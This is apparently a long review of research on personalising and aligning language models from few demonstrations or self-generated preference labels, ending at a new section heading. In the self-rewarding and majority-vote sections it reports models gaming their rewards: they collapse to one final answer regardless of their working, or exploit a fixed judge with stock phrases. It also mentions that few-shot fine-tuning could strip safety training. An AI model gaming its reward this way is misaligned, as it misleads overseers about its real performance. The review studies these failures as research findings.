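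These results also depend on GPT-4's ability to recognise style. Shaikh and colleagues tested it on pairs of human texts about the same topic, and it identified the right author 82% of the time. When the alternative was a text GPT-4 had written without examples, it picked the human text 98.8% of the time, so it didn't simply favour its own writing. In the benchmark, however, it usually had to choose between two imitations, which is probably harder. Random errors would pull all the win rates towards 50% and understate real differences, while a consistent bias could favour one method.

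The judge also did not assess whether the texts were true. For the news articles, the model received only an opening sentence and had to make up the rest. DITTO's story about two failing Japanese banks, for example, quotes the finance minister. A newspaper couldn't use an article like that, even if it closely matched the reporter's style.

### The study with 16 people

Shaikh and colleagues also asked people to judge emails written for them. They recruited 16 participants on Twitter, many of them PhD students with experience of prompting language models. Each participant chose four email tasks, supplied two demonstrations for each of two tasks, and kept the other two tasks for testing. They then compared emails from five methods without knowing which method had produced each one.

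| Method | Win rate |
|---|---|
| DITTO | 68.8% |
| SFT | 55.5% |
| GPT-4, with examples | 51.6% |
| GPT-4, with the participant's own prompt | 46.9% |
| GPT-4, no examples | 27.3% |

DITTO's lead over each of the other methods was statistically significant, but the study was small. Each method wrote one email for each of 32 test tasks and took part in 128 comparisons. DITTO won 88 of its 128, and SFT won 71. Even if the comparisons were independent, DITTO's true win rate could be from about 60% to 76%. They weren't fully independent, because a single bad email could lose all four of its comparisons.

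The participants' own prompts did slightly worse than their examples, even though they could revise the prompts as they went. This fits the idea that people find it easier to show a style than to describe it. Compared with DITTO, GPT-4 with examples still overused words such as "appreciate" and "greatly" and stock phrases about hoping a message finds the reader well.

Participants saw a GPT-4 draft for each task, which they could edit or ignore, and many of the demonstrations began as these drafts. The edit distance between draft and demonstration averaged 0.43, where 0 means identical. One participant replaced a polite recommendation of the film *Inception* with an excited email about *Tenet*. Another kept GPT-4's subject line and formal structure but rewrote the request. The study therefore doesn't show how DITTO performs without help from a strong model. The author benchmark is better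 evidence of that, since people wrote all of its demonstrations themselves.

*Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) points out that people may improve a draft only partly, so a model that learns to reproduce the edited version can fall short of what they wanted. The edit still shows that they preferred the new version to the old one. DITTO discards that comparison because it pairs the edited email with Mistral's responses, not GPT-4's draft. If the researcher edits drafts from the model she is training, she can save each draft and its edited version as an extra pair.

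### Which parts of the method matter

Shaikh and colleagues removed or changed one part of DITTO at a time and measured the win rate on CMCC:

| Version of DITTO | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Full method | 70.1% |
| No pairs between versions of the model | 68.1% |
| No pairs between demonstrations and earlier versions | 63.6% |
| All responses sampled at the start | 57.3% |
| Reference model updated during training | 45.8% |

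The pairs between versions contributed only two points, and they depend on the least secure assumption, which is that the model improves every round. A developer who doubts this can leave these pairs out and lose little performance. Fresh samples mattered far more, probably because a model stops making its early mistakes and then learns little from seeing them again.

Updating the reference model, as SPIN does, was the most harmful change. Shaikh and colleagues suspect that it leads to overfitting, and the DPO loss suggests how. With a fixed reference model, the margin for a pair reflects everything the model has learned about it since SFT, so pairs that the model already orders well lose influence. Resetting the reference model returns every margin to zero, so the same seven demonstrations regain their full influence in each round. This matters less with 50,000 demonstrations, because no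 single text appears often.

More rounds and more samples both helped, up to a point. Going from one round to four raised the win rate by 31.5% in relative terms, but performance fell after more than six rounds. Sampling ten responses per prompt instead of two gave a relative gain of 21% and made results more even across authors, while sampling more than ten added little.

Extra demonstrations also had diminishing returns. Compared with training on a single demonstration, three improved the win rate by 11.9% and seven by 15.4%. Which emails the researcher chooses may matter more than how many she uses. DITTO's advantage over prompting tended to be larger when an author's demonstrations were more alike, with a correlation of 0.42, although 20 authors are too few to rule out chance. It would still be sensible to train on her emails to her advisor separately from those to her friends.

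### Whether the model must already do the task well

The benchmark supports part of the claim that DITTO doesn't need a model that already performs well. Mistral had the lowest win rate on both datasets without examples but became the best imitator of the seven with DITTO, so it didn't need to write in an author's style beforehand.

The model had to be able to write a coherent essay or article when asked, and Mistral 7B Instruct could do that from the start. Shaikh and colleagues wondered whether its instruction training was a handicap because it gave the model a default style too strong for a few examples to overcome. If so, the base version of Mistral should have adapted more easily, but it won only 9.4% of comparisons against DITTO when prompted with examples and 10.4% after SFT.

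These figures don't include a test of DITTO starting from the base model, and they don't separate the effect of following instructions from that of being good at the task. A better test would start with a model that follows instructions but fails at the task, such as a small model asked for legal arguments. Nearly all of its pairs would be in the right order, but seven demonstrations seem unlikely to teach it both the law and one lawyer's style.

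The paper covers only one model, which has 7 billion parameters. The safest reading is that DITTO can redirect an ability the model already has, but has not been shown to create a new one.

### Four demonstrations against 500 judged pairs

Instead of writing demonstrations, the researcher could judge pairs of the model's drafts. To compare the two approaches, one of the paper's authors wrote four demonstrations and labelled 500 pairs of responses from Mistral. Shaikh and colleagues trained one model on the demonstrations with DITTO and others on up to 500 of the pairs with DPO.

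Training the original model on labelled pairs of its own outputs never brought it close to DITTO. Labels helped when the pairs came from a model already fine-tuned on the demonstrations, but 500 were still not enough to match DITTO. The paper concludes that demonstrations are at least ten times as efficient as labelled pairs.

This was a very favourable case for demonstrations. The four emails announce a lab outing for ice cream and a cancelled seminar. One contains "EYE SCREAM", and another ends "Be there or be a melted ice cream cone". Mistral would almost never write like that by itself, so neither draft in a pair would resemble the target, and choosing between them would convey little. If the author had wanted shorter emails, many pairs would have contained a shorter and a longer draft, and the labels would have been much more useful.

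The comparison also gives DITTO an advantage unrelated to demonstrations. DITTO sampled new responses as the model changed, whereas the labelled pairs came from a fixed model. In the tests on CMCC, DITTO scored almost 13 points lower when it sampled everything at the start. A fairer test would have let the author label fresh pairs after each round. There were also only 20 final comparisons, so an observed win rate of 50% is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 27% to 73%.

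The experiment also doesn't measure effort. Choosing between two short emails takes seconds, while writing a good one can take several minutes, and writing a report can take longer. Someone deciding whether to collect demonstrations or comparisons should compare what each achieves in an hour of work.

The result supports the criticism that comparisons between a model's own responses can't teach something that almost never appears in those responses. Shaikh and colleagues go too far in calling it "especially damning" for methods such as Constitutional AI, which compare responses from the model itself. The experiment involved one person, an unusual personal style and no written principles, whereas Constitutional AI aims at qualities such as harmlessness, on which a model's responses may already differ.

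### Forgetting and unstable outputs

Training on one person's writing can damage other abilities. Shaikh and colleagues used HumanEval, a set of programming problems, to test a model trained on one CMCC author. The share it solved on the first attempt fell from 31% to 13%. Some models refused to program and answered that they had no idea how to write code, presumably because a student writing about politics might say that.

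The DITTO experiments used LoRA, which stores the changes from training in a small add-on and leaves the original model intact, so a developer can switch the add-on off for other tasks. When the original model selected which requests needed the add-on, the score on HumanEval, a coding benchmark, returned to 31%. But leaving the add-on off for every request would give the same score, so the test doesn't show that the model would select correctly for emails. Telling a coding problem from an email is also easier than telling an email to a close colleague from one to a stranger.

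Shaikh and colleagues also suspect that DITTO would be especially useful for removing a model's alignment, since a few demonstrations of unwanted behaviour might be enough. They did not test this, or whether harmless demonstrations accidentally weaken safety training. Given how much programming ability one model lost, a developer should check for both lost abilities and weakened safety training.

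Self-distillation is an alternative to keeping a separate add-on for each skill. Shenfeld and colleagues report that a single model learned several skills in sequence with SDFT, their self-distillation method, without getting worse at the earlier ones. The method depends on the model making good use of an example in its prompt, which Mistral did poorly in the author benchmark.

Other researchers found a further problem when they reran DITTO for *Tuning-Free Personalized Alignment via Trial-Error-Explain In-Context Learning* (Cho, Sharma and colleagues, 2025). The trained models sometimes repeated themselves or printed fragments of the formatting that separates a user's message from the reply. The researchers discarded these outputs and sampled again until they had enough clean ones. Their results therefore show DITTO without these failures, and anyone using it would need a similar filter.

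### Later tests against prompting

Cho, who also worked on DITTO, and colleagues turned its central idea into a prompting method called TICL. The model writes a draft for one of the demonstration prompts, compares it with the demonstration and explains how the styles differ. The draft and the explanation then go into the prompt as an example of what to avoid. Repeating these steps adds more of the model's own mistakes to the prompt without any training.

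TICL was tested on GPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet with the same two datasets. GPT-4o also judged which of two texts was closer to five samples of the author's writing.

| Method | Against DITTO, CMCC | Against DITTO, CCAT | Against the author, CMCC | Against the author, CCAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DITTO (Mistral 7B) | – | – | 25.0% | 10.0% |
| GPT-4o, with examples | 42.5% | 76.5% | 21.0% | 25.5% |
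| GPT-4o, TICL | 53.0% | 82.5% | 31.0% | 28.0% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet, with examples | 74.0% | 86.5% | 43.5% | 53.5% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet, TICL | 79.5% | 91.5% | 54.5% | 57.0% |

Claude 3 Sonnet, given only examples in its prompt, easily beat DITTO, which was running on a much smaller model. The result is a reason for anyone with access to a stronger model to try prompting it first, but the difference in model size means it doesn't show that prompting is the better method. Cho and colleagues suspect that Claude's initial training included some of the CCAT articles, so the CMCC results are more reliable.

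Comparing DITTO's outputs with the authors' real texts tests the idea that it can surpass the demonstrator. DITTO lost 75% of these comparisons on CMCC and 90% on CCAT, so by this measure of style it was still well short of the people it was imitating.

Cho and colleagues also improved the judge. Given five samples of the author's writing, a list of stylistic features to consider and a request for reasons, GPT-4o identified the right author in 89.5% of CMCC pairs. With one sample, its accuracy was about 78%. Three human annotators who saw five samples reached 85.4%. The researcher can copy this setup, but she should avoid asking for a separate score for each text, because that version was right only 55% of the time, mostly because it gave both texts the same score.

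In TICL's tests on CMCC, adding rejected responses (the model's own failed drafts) without explanations raised the win rate against the author by only 2.5 points for each model. Adding explanations raised it by another 7.5 points for GPT-4o and 8.5 for Claude. DPO doesn't use explanations, so DITTO can learn what is wrong with a draft only through repeated comparisons. Using the other model's finished prompt worked worse than using plain examples, which suggests that each model learns best from its own mistakes. DITTO benefited similarly from fresh samples from the trained model.

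TICL worked poorly on Mistral 7B Instruct and GPT-4o mini, which tended to copy the bad examples. A small model may therefore still need training. But *HyPerAlign* (2025) gave models a written description of the author's style instead of failed drafts. A model with 70 billion parameters wrote the descriptions, and Mistral 7B Instruct followed them. For five CMCC authors, its win rates against DITTO were 86%, 80%, 31%, 92% and 60%. So for four of the five authors, a small model with instructions from a larger one did better than a small model trained on the demonstrations. Gemini 1.5 Flash was the only judge, so people still need to confirm these results.

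Prompting has limits too. In *Catch Me If You Can?*, Wang, Tripto and colleagues (2025) gave six models five writing samples from each of 400 ordinary authors. They checked the results with specialised authorship classifiers rather than a language model. The classifiers accepted about 96% of the generated emails as the author's work, but only 17–21% of the blog posts. They also accepted about 85% of emails generated without any examples, so much of the match must have come from the subject matter.

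Giving the models ten examples instead of two made little difference. Choosing examples on the same topic as the new text cut the share of emails that another classifier traced to the right author from 69% to 36%. Since DITTO seemed to benefit from similar demonstrations, the researcher might choose emails with a similar tone and purpose but varied subjects. Wang, Tripto and colleagues didn't test any fine-tuned models, so their results don't show whether DITTO would do better on informal writing.

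Revising drafts during generation has helped only slightly. *Iterative Critique-Refine Framework for Enhancing LLM Personalization* (2025) used one model to critique another's emails and request changes, on 27 prompts from DITTO's version of CMCC. Scores from three judges were 0.002 to 0.058 higher than those for a simpler method, which ranged from 0.33 to 0.69. *Personalize Your LLM* (Zhang, Adila and colleagues, 2025) instead adjusts the model's internal signals, using preference data that the model generates for each user. It reports an average improvement of 40% over two other personalisation methods, without fine-tuning a model for every user.

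Fine-tuning can work without any comparisons when there is far more text to train on. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) describes training GPT-4o on whole books by an author, which used 583 times as many tokens on average as putting examples in a prompt. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) found that the correlation between experts' ratings of style and of quality fell from 0.64 for prompted models to 0.39 after fine-tuning. The ratings of prompted models were perhaps more correlated because clichés and other signs of AI writing lowered both. Among general readers, the correlation fell only from 0.52 to 0.45. Once a model can imitate an author well, a judge that checks only style will therefore miss much of what an expert cares about.

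## Letting the model judge or revise its own outputs

An expert's demonstrations cover only the prompts she has answered, and there may be no stronger model to cover the rest. The trained model can then produce the preference labels itself, either by writing several responses to a prompt and scoring them, or by writing one response and revising it, with the revision marked as chosen. These labels are only as good as the model's ability to recognise or repair a weak response, so most of these methods use more outside data than their names suggest.

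### Written principles

In 2022, Bai and colleagues set out to train Anthropic's assistant to be harmless without asking people to label harmful responses. They wrote 16 principles describing what to avoid. Then they took a model already trained to be helpful and gave it a prompt designed to elicit harm. They asked it to criticise its own answer under a randomly chosen principle and then rewrite the answer. In one example, the model recommended an app for getting into a neighbour's wifi. It then criticised this as an invasion of privacy and advised against it in the revised answer.

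"Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback" collected four successive revisions for each of 182,831 prompts. The first revision usually removed most of the harmful content. Further revisions scored higher for harmlessness but lower for helpfulness, according to reward models trained on human labels. The critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, yet the revisions were generally less harmful than the originals, so a model can apparently fix a response without correctly explaining what is wrong with it. Large models revised almost as well with no critique at all.

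The revisions served only as SFT examples, and the preference pairs came from a second stage. The fine-tuned model wrote two new responses to each prompt, and a separate language model picked the better one according to a randomly selected principle. A reward model then learned from 182,831 of these pairs and from 135,296 pairs that people had labelled for helpfulness, so the claim to need no human labels applies only to harm. People also wrote many of the prompts.

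Bai and colleagues also had to decide how much confidence to place in each label. If the judge gives one response a probability $p$ of being better, a reward model fits that label best when the gap between its two scores is $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. That gap is 4.6 for a probability of 99% and 0.4 for 60%. When the judge answered directly, its probabilities were fairly accurate, and training on them worked much better than rounding them to 0 or 1. When the judge reasoned first, its probabilities were close to 0 or 1 for every choice. Limiting them to between 40% and 60% gave better results, and without a limit the trained model learned to write more extreme responses.

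Crowdworkers compared the resulting 52-billion-parameter models with others trained entirely on human labels. They found the models trained on AI labels more harmless, with little loss of helpfulness. But the comparison favoured the new method, because the models trained on human labels had learned a different standard from the one in the test. The people who labelled the older data had rewarded evasive answers, whereas the evaluators had instructions to prefer answers that explained their objections. When the standard changes, a developer can edit a written principle much faster than people can relabel 100,000 pairs.

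Training for too long produced harsh replies and stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for". The judge was fixed and separate from the trained model, so these two properties together are not enough to prevent a model from exploiting what its judge rewards.

### A model that scores its own responses

In 2024, Yuan and colleagues trained one model both to write responses and to judge them. They fine-tuned the base version of Llama 2 70B on human data from Open Assistant, a public collection of conversations. The data included 3,200 human-written responses and 1,630 examples of judging. For the judging examples, a model wrote justifications and scores, and the researchers kept those that agreed with human rankings.

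Each round of self-judged training then worked as follows:

1. Sample four responses to each new prompt.
2. Have the same model score each response out of five, three times, and average the scores.
3. Pair the highest-scoring response with the lowest-scoring one, and discard ties.
4. Train on the pairs with DPO, and use the new model for the next round.

The first round used 3,964 pairs and the second 6,942. The process also used two outside models. Llama 2-Chat 70B wrote the new prompts, and Claude 2 compared saved versions of the model to decide when to stop training.

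| Model | AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate | Average response length | Agreement with human rankings | GSM8K (maths) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on responses only | – | – | 65.1% | 50.72 |
| SFT on responses and judging examples | 9.94% | 1,092 | 78.7% | 60.27 |
| After one self-judged round | 15.38% | 1,552 | 80.4% | 59.29 |
| After two self-judged rounds | 20.44% | 2,552 | 81.7% | 57.70 |

Most of the model's improvement at judging came from human data. The examples based on human rankings raised agreement by 13.6 points. The two self-judged rounds together added 3.0, even though the new pairs contained no judging examples.

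Responses also became 2.3 times as long, and the win rates in the table are not corrected for length. Yuan and colleagues also compared responses to 50 prompts themselves, without knowing which model wrote which, and preferred the later versions. This supports the automatic results but doesn't separate quality from length. They acknowledge that they ran the process in only one setting and did not establish whether the model could exploit its own scoring.

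The scoring instruction greatly affected the SFT model's agreement with human rankings. Agreement was 65.1% when the model was asked to add a point for each criterion a response met, and 26.6% with a multiple-choice version of a five-point scale. The lower figure is below the 50% expected from guessing, perhaps because tied scores counted as errors. A poor result on a judging test may therefore come from the instruction, so a developer should try another before giving up on the model.

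Maths and logical reasoning improved least. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the method mainly helps a model use knowledge it already has. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) also reports that earlier self-rewarding methods do badly on maths. Its method instead has the model judge each step of a solution.

### Scores without a written verdict

A model trained with DPO can also judge its own outputs, using the log-ratio in the DPO loss, multiplied by $\beta$, as a score for any response. DICE (2024) uses this *implicit reward* to rank new samples, then runs DPO again on the resulting pairs.

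The developer needs only the two models' probabilities, with no judging instruction. But the model must already have learned from preference pairs, and its scores will repeat the biases in those pairs. If the original judge favoured long emails, the implicit reward probably will too. The reference model has to be the earlier one, because a copy of the current model would give every response a score of zero.

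A simpler score is the model's own log-probability for a response. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026), which offers theoretical guarantees for self-rewarding training, uses this score in one version of its procedure. Higher-probability responses gain probability at the expense of others. With DPO's usual scaling and an exact fit in each round, the new model would be

$$\pi_{t+1}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_t(y \mid x)^{1 + 1/\beta}$$

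Suppose the model can write only two emails, one with pleasantries and one without, and writes the one with pleasantries 60% of the time. With $\beta = 1$, that share rises to 69% after one round, 84% after two and 96% after three. Over the three rounds, the chance that two samples differ falls from 48% to 7%. This helps if the model's most likely response is also its best. Here the researcher gets more of the emails she dislikes, and soon has hardly any alternatives to compare. Guarantees for this kind of score therefore don't directly apply to the written judgements that Yuan and colleagues used.

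### Learning to revise

A model can also learn to improve drafts from a limited set of examples and then apply that skill to new prompts. Dong, Dong and colleagues (2025) did this with a method called SynPO in *Self-Boosting Large Language Models with Synthetic Preference Data*. They began with 18,000 prompts and GPT-4 Turbo's responses to them. In each round, they trained a copy of the initial model, the improver, to turn the current model's response into GPT-4 Turbo's. The improver then revised the current model's responses to 50,000 new prompts. Another copy of the initial model, trained to write prompts from a few keywords, had generated those prompts.

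The revision becomes the chosen response. The rejected response comes from the model before the first round, so in later rounds it is no longer the draft that was revised. This should keep the quality gap between the two responses wide even as the current model improves. A separate reward model also removes pairs that are too close in quality.

The table shows length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0. Dong and colleagues tested SFT on the demonstrations alone only with Llama 3.

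| Training data | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 6.6% | 5.4% |
| SFT on the 18,000 demonstrations | – | 20.1% |
| UltraFeedback pairs | 21.5% | 22.0% |
| Own samples ranked by a reward model, four rounds | 11.6% | 14.2% |
| Self-rewarding, four rounds | 26.1% | 24.8% |
| SynPO, four rounds | 34.0% | 32.1% |

SynPO did best, but the demonstrations explain much of the gain. For Llama 3, training on them alone produced more than half of SynPO's improvement over the starting model. They probably helped self-rewarding too, since it used the same demonstrations plus 16,000 judging examples from GPT-4 Turbo. The method that ranked the model's own samples used no such demonstrations and did much worse, even though it used the same reward models as SynPO.

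More rounds did not always improve scores. Both models peaked in the third round on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests. Mistral's GSM8K score fell from 34.72 to 25.26 by the third round and recovered only partly in the fourth, while Llama's rose. Dong and colleagues attribute this difference to Llama's better filter, a reward model with 8 billion parameters, compared with 0.4 billion for Mistral's.

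SGPO, introduced by Lee and colleagues, uses one model to both write and revise responses. They argue that SynPO's separate improver gradually diverges from the model whose responses it revises. They also filter out training revisions to which the model assigns unusually low probability, so that it learns from changes it could plausibly make. But SGPO's model needs to see a demonstration for the same prompt when it revises a response, whereas SynPO needs demonstrations only to train its improver. If the researcher has 50 emails and 5,000 other prompts, SynPO fits better, although neither paper tests a set that small.

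### Generating the prompts as well

Yin, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Large Language Models via Fully Self-Synthetic Data*, went further with a method called SAO. The model plays a character from a public collection of personas and writes a prompt that character might ask. It then writes two responses and picks the better one. The researchers trained on 60,000 such pairs with SimPO, which works without a reference model:

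$$-\log \sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log \pi(y_w \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log \pi(y_l \mid x) - \gamma\right)$$

The term $\gamma$ sets a target for the minimum gap between the two responses. Gemma 2 9B's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 51.1% to 69.2%, while its average over six general benchmarks barely changed. Llama 3 8B's win rate rose from 22.9% to 33.3%. Both models had already been trained to follow instructions, so "fully self-synthetic" describes only the last stage of training.

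Yin and colleagues then compared judges using 10,000 prompts, with Qwen2 72B deciding the final win rates.

| Source of the labels for Gemma's training | Win rate | Length-corrected win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 39.3% | 56.5% |
| Gemma itself | 74.0% | 70.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 68.5% | 71.5% |
| GPT-4o | 52.8% | 63.4% |
| ArmoRM, a reward model | 41.4% | – |
| Random choice | 8.8% | – |
| The shorter response | 3.3% | – |

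After the correction for length, GPT-4o mini did slightly better as a judge than the model itself, although the paper concludes that self-judging clearly beats the alternatives. GPT-4o still trailed both. A model's own judgements can therefore be competitive with a stronger judge's, at least on general chat evaluated by another language model. A second round of training raised the raw win rate by another 12 points but the corrected rate by only about 4, so length again accounts for part of the result.

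In this setup, training on randomly labeled pairs did far worse than no training, perhaps because SimPO has no reference model to keep the trained model near its starting point. Developers shouldn't assume that uninformative pairs are harmless, even though right and wrong labels chosen at random should in principle roughly cancel out.

When Gemma and Llama swapped roles, the choice of judge mattered more than the choice of writer, although the experiment involved only two models of similar size. With Gemma as judge, pairs written by Llama led to a score of 67.3% after length correction, close to the 70.3% from Gemma's own pairs. With Llama as judge, Gemma's pairs led to only 58.4%.

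Gemma also did better when trained on its own prompts than on UltraFeedback's, with raw win rates of 72.3% and 55.8% respectively. Yin and colleagues suspect that it was bad at judging answers to UltraFeedback's maths and reasoning problems. If so, part of SAO's success comes from avoiding questions whose answers the model can't judge well.

### Errors that the model's own scores hide

When the same model writes and judges, it can make the same mistake in both roles. Suppose 60% of its answers to a factual question repeat a misconception and the rest are correct. About 48% of random pairs will then contain one right answer and one wrong one. If the model prefers the wrong answer in 80% of those pairs, training on its labels will make the misconception more common, while the average score it gives its own answers goes up.

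*Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, notes that most self-improvement methods improve the responses but not the judge. Having the model check its own judgements may catch careless errors, but it is unlikely to correct a false belief that affects both its responses and its judgements, which requires a source of truth outside the model.

Self-judged pairs can also lose their contrast as the model's responses to a prompt become more alike, until the best and worst of four may differ only in wording. To guard against this, Yuan and colleagues discard ties and SynPO filters out pairs with small differences. The share of prompts that still yield a usable pair is therefore worth recording. If it falls steadily, the model is either running out of things to improve or converging on one kind of answer, and a person has to read samples to find out which.

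### Training on a majority vote

The clearest demonstration of collapse comes from maths, where a program can check the final answers. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) had Qwen2.5-Math 7B write 32 solutions to each problem. They treated the most common answer as correct and rewarded every solution that agreed with it. This method, self-rewarded training (SRT), uses reinforcement learning and builds no pairs, but like the methods above, it uses the model's own outputs to determine what counts as better.

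Each update subtracts the problem's average reward from each solution's reward. If 20 of 32 solutions agree, the average is 0.625, so those 20 get +0.375 and the other 12 get −0.625. Once all 32 agree, every solution gets zero and the problem has no further effect.

The researchers trained on three sets of problems and tested on three others from recent competitions. For comparison, they ran the same training with the true answers. At its peak, SRT roughly doubled the starting model's accuracy, whichever set it trained on. After training on MATH or past problems from the AIME competition, it matched the best result from training with true answers. After training on DAPO, the hardest set, it reached about 75% of the best result with true answers.

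Accuracy on the DAPO run then peaked after about 400–600 steps and fell sharply, while accuracy in training with true answers kept improving. At the same time, the model's reward for its own answers and its KL divergence from the starting model both jumped. The model had begun writing nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem. Training on MATH for more than two passes through the data led to a similar collapse.

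The objective naturally leads to collapse, because a model that gives one answer to everything always agrees with itself and earns the maximum reward. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) shows this in a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model trained on science questions. On a question about preparing a sugar solution, the model correctly calculated that 68.4 grams of sugar were needed, then gave its final answer as 0. It also answered 0 to a question about a spinning wheel after deriving the right formula. Both responses earned full reward. The model could still do the work, so it did not fail for lack of knowledge.

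A majority vote can also fail on a single question. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that rewarding agreement drives a model towards the answer it is already most likely to give. If 40% of its answers are right and the rest are spread across many different wrong answers, accuracy on that question should approach 100%. If 40% give the same wrong answer and 30% are right, accuracy should approach zero. Accuracy can therefore improve early in training when the most common answer is usually right, even though the same process makes some answers worse.

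Shafayat and colleagues also applied SRT directly to test questions, without using their answers. This gave small improvements over the starting model's majority vote. The model again settled on one answer per question, but accuracy stayed high. The researchers suggest that because one of the tests had only 30 questions, the model was soon giving consistent answers to all of them and stopped changing. A large training set keeps supplying questions on which the model's answers still differ, so training keeps pushing it toward a shortcut.

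Shafayat and colleagues used a single model for all their experiments, and researchers still disagree about when training a model on its own judgements works. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) lists earlier findings that some gains come from rewards unrelated to correctness, or from test material the model had already seen. A useful check is to train a second copy with random rewards, because if that copy improves as much, the model's judgements didn't cause the gains.

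### Ways to prevent collapse

The simplest remedy Shafayat and colleagues tested was to stop training before accuracy collapsed. They set aside 1% of DAPO, about 174 problems, and used the true answers to find when accuracy peaked. Accuracy on the other test sets was close to its peak at the same point. A set this small is enough to detect a collapse but not a subtle decline. At 30% accuracy with one answer per problem, the uncertainty is about seven percentage points either way. In the email task, the researcher could read a few dozen drafts after each round, mixed with drafts from the previous version of the model, without knowing which version wrote each one.

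Keeping the judge fixed also helped. When the starting model's majority votes supplied all the labels, training remained stable and did about as well as SRT, because the model could no longer raise its reward by changing what counted as correct. But it also couldn't correct the starting model's mistakes in the labels, so the judge can't improve along with the writer. A model can still learn to exploit a fixed judge, given enough training, as the stock phrases in Bai and colleagues' experiment show.

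Training on easier problems also delayed the collapse. The researchers kept the third of DAPO that was easiest for the starting model, judged either by its accuracy or by how often its answers agreed. The second measure needs no true answers. Training on either subset avoided collapse through three passes and reached about the same accuracy as training on the full set with true answers. This fits how majority voting works, because the majority answer is more likely to be right on easy problems.

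*Co-rewarding* (2025) tries to make the signal harder to exploit by using each question in both its original wording and a paraphrase. In its experiments, the performance of majority voting declined sharply with all three Qwen models, while the new method stayed stable. But a model that gives the same answer to every question would also be consistent across paraphrases, so some true answers are still needed.

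Fresh human data is the least tested of these remedies. Bai and colleagues mixed human labels with AI ones, but the human labels came from an existing dataset, and Yuan and colleagues collected no new human judgements between rounds. Shafayat and colleagues leave adding labelled problems to future work. New labels would probably be most valuable on the model's latest outputs, because older labels contain little information about its new habits. If the researcher finds that her model has started ending every email with the same cheerful sentence, a few pairs in which she rejects that sentence would provide a correction that the model's own scores can't.

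## Pairing a weak model's responses with a weaker model's

Geng and colleagues propose that preference pairs can improve a model even if neither response is better than what the model already writes. They suggest that the model learns from the quality difference within each pair, which they call the *delta*. They rank responses by the size of the model that wrote them instead of using a judge.

Suppose the model being trained usually puts the request in the second paragraph of an email. A small model's draft puts it in the third paragraph, and an even smaller model's draft puts it in the fifth. The researcher wouldn't send either draft, and SFT on the better one would make the model worse. DPO on the pair rewards moving the request forward, so the model might continue in that direction and start putting the request in the first paragraph.

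Geng and colleagues first saw this effect with UltraFeedback. They removed all responses from models that ranked near or above Llama 3.2 3B on a public leaderboard, then trained Llama 3.1 8B on the rest. SFT on the chosen responses lowered the model's average score on eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 56.1, while DPO on the pairs raised it from 63.9 to 64.5.

### The bold-headings experiment

Geng and colleagues defined quality as the number of bold headings in a response so that they could control it exactly. They then trained Llama 3.2 3B on responses with different numbers of headings.

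| Training | Headings in chosen response | Headings in rejected response | Average headings after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 5.9 |
| SFT | 9 | – | 24.6 |
| SFT | 3 | – | 4.4 |
| SFT | 2 | – | 2.9 |
| DPO | 3 | 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO | 2 | 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO | 3 | 3 | 6.1 |

SFT on responses with three headings reduced the number of headings the model wrote. DPO on pairs where the chosen response had three headings and the rejected one had two raised the number to 81.1, far more than in any response in the data. Reversing the pairs had the opposite effect, and pairs with equal numbers of headings changed almost nothing, so the increase came from the difference between the two responses in each pair.

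The experiment also shows that this kind of training can overshoot badly, as the model ended up turning nearly every word into a heading. A pair indicates which way to change but not how far, and the reference model slows the drift without setting a target. This matters little for maths, where more correct answers are always better, but a lot for length or tone. If the researcher trains on pairs that favour shorter emails, she may get emails too short to be polite.

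A second experiment used general quality instead of headings. Llama 3.1 8B answered 50,000 prompts, and each answer was paired, as the chosen response, with a rejected one from Llama 3.2 3B. DPO on these pairs raised the 8B model's average from 63.9 to 64.3, while SFT on its own answers lowered it to 62.7 and DPO on the reversed pairs lowered it to 63.2. The gain was very small, but this is the cleanest test of the idea because the chosen responses are exactly as good as what the model already writes.

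### Replacing the Tülu 3 data

In their main test, Geng and colleagues kept the prompts and starting model from *Tulu 3* but replaced its judged responses. The recipe has three steps:

1. Have Qwen 2.5 3B write the chosen response to each of 264,806 prompts.
2. Have Qwen 2.5 1.5B, the next-smallest model in the family, write the rejected response.
3. Train the 8-billion-parameter Tülu model, as it stood after SFT, on these pairs with DPO.

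They repeated this with two other pairs of models. The table gives averages over 11 benchmarks.

| Preference data | Average of the model that wrote the chosen responses | Average of the trained model |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Tülu 3 data | Many models | 63.0 |

The best pair matched the Tülu 3 data, even though GPT-4o rated the chosen responses in the Tülu 3 data higher, at 4.44 out of 5 compared with 3.98. Responses from the same two Qwen models also improved a different starting model, OLMo 2 7B, raising its average from 50.0 to 55.0, compared with 54.8 for its original judged dataset.

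Ranking by model size agreed with GPT-4o's choice on 80.5% of pairs. Training on GPT-4o's labels worked about as well as training on the size ranking, with a slightly lower average score of 62.9. Most of the difference came from AlpacaEval, which corrects for length, because GPT-4o's labels led the model to write longer responses.

Geng and colleagues read some of the pairs and found that sometimes only the larger model was right, and sometimes it gave more detail. On questions with short answers, the larger model sometimes worked through the problem while the smaller one gave only the answer. This last difference suggests how a student could surpass both models, by learning the habit of working through a problem and applying it with its own greater knowledge.

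Model size is a much poorer guide to a personal standard, since a larger model's emails are no more likely to sound like the researcher. It would suit her better to pair a weak model's drafts with her own light edits, an approach Geng and colleagues also suggest.

### Where the gains stop

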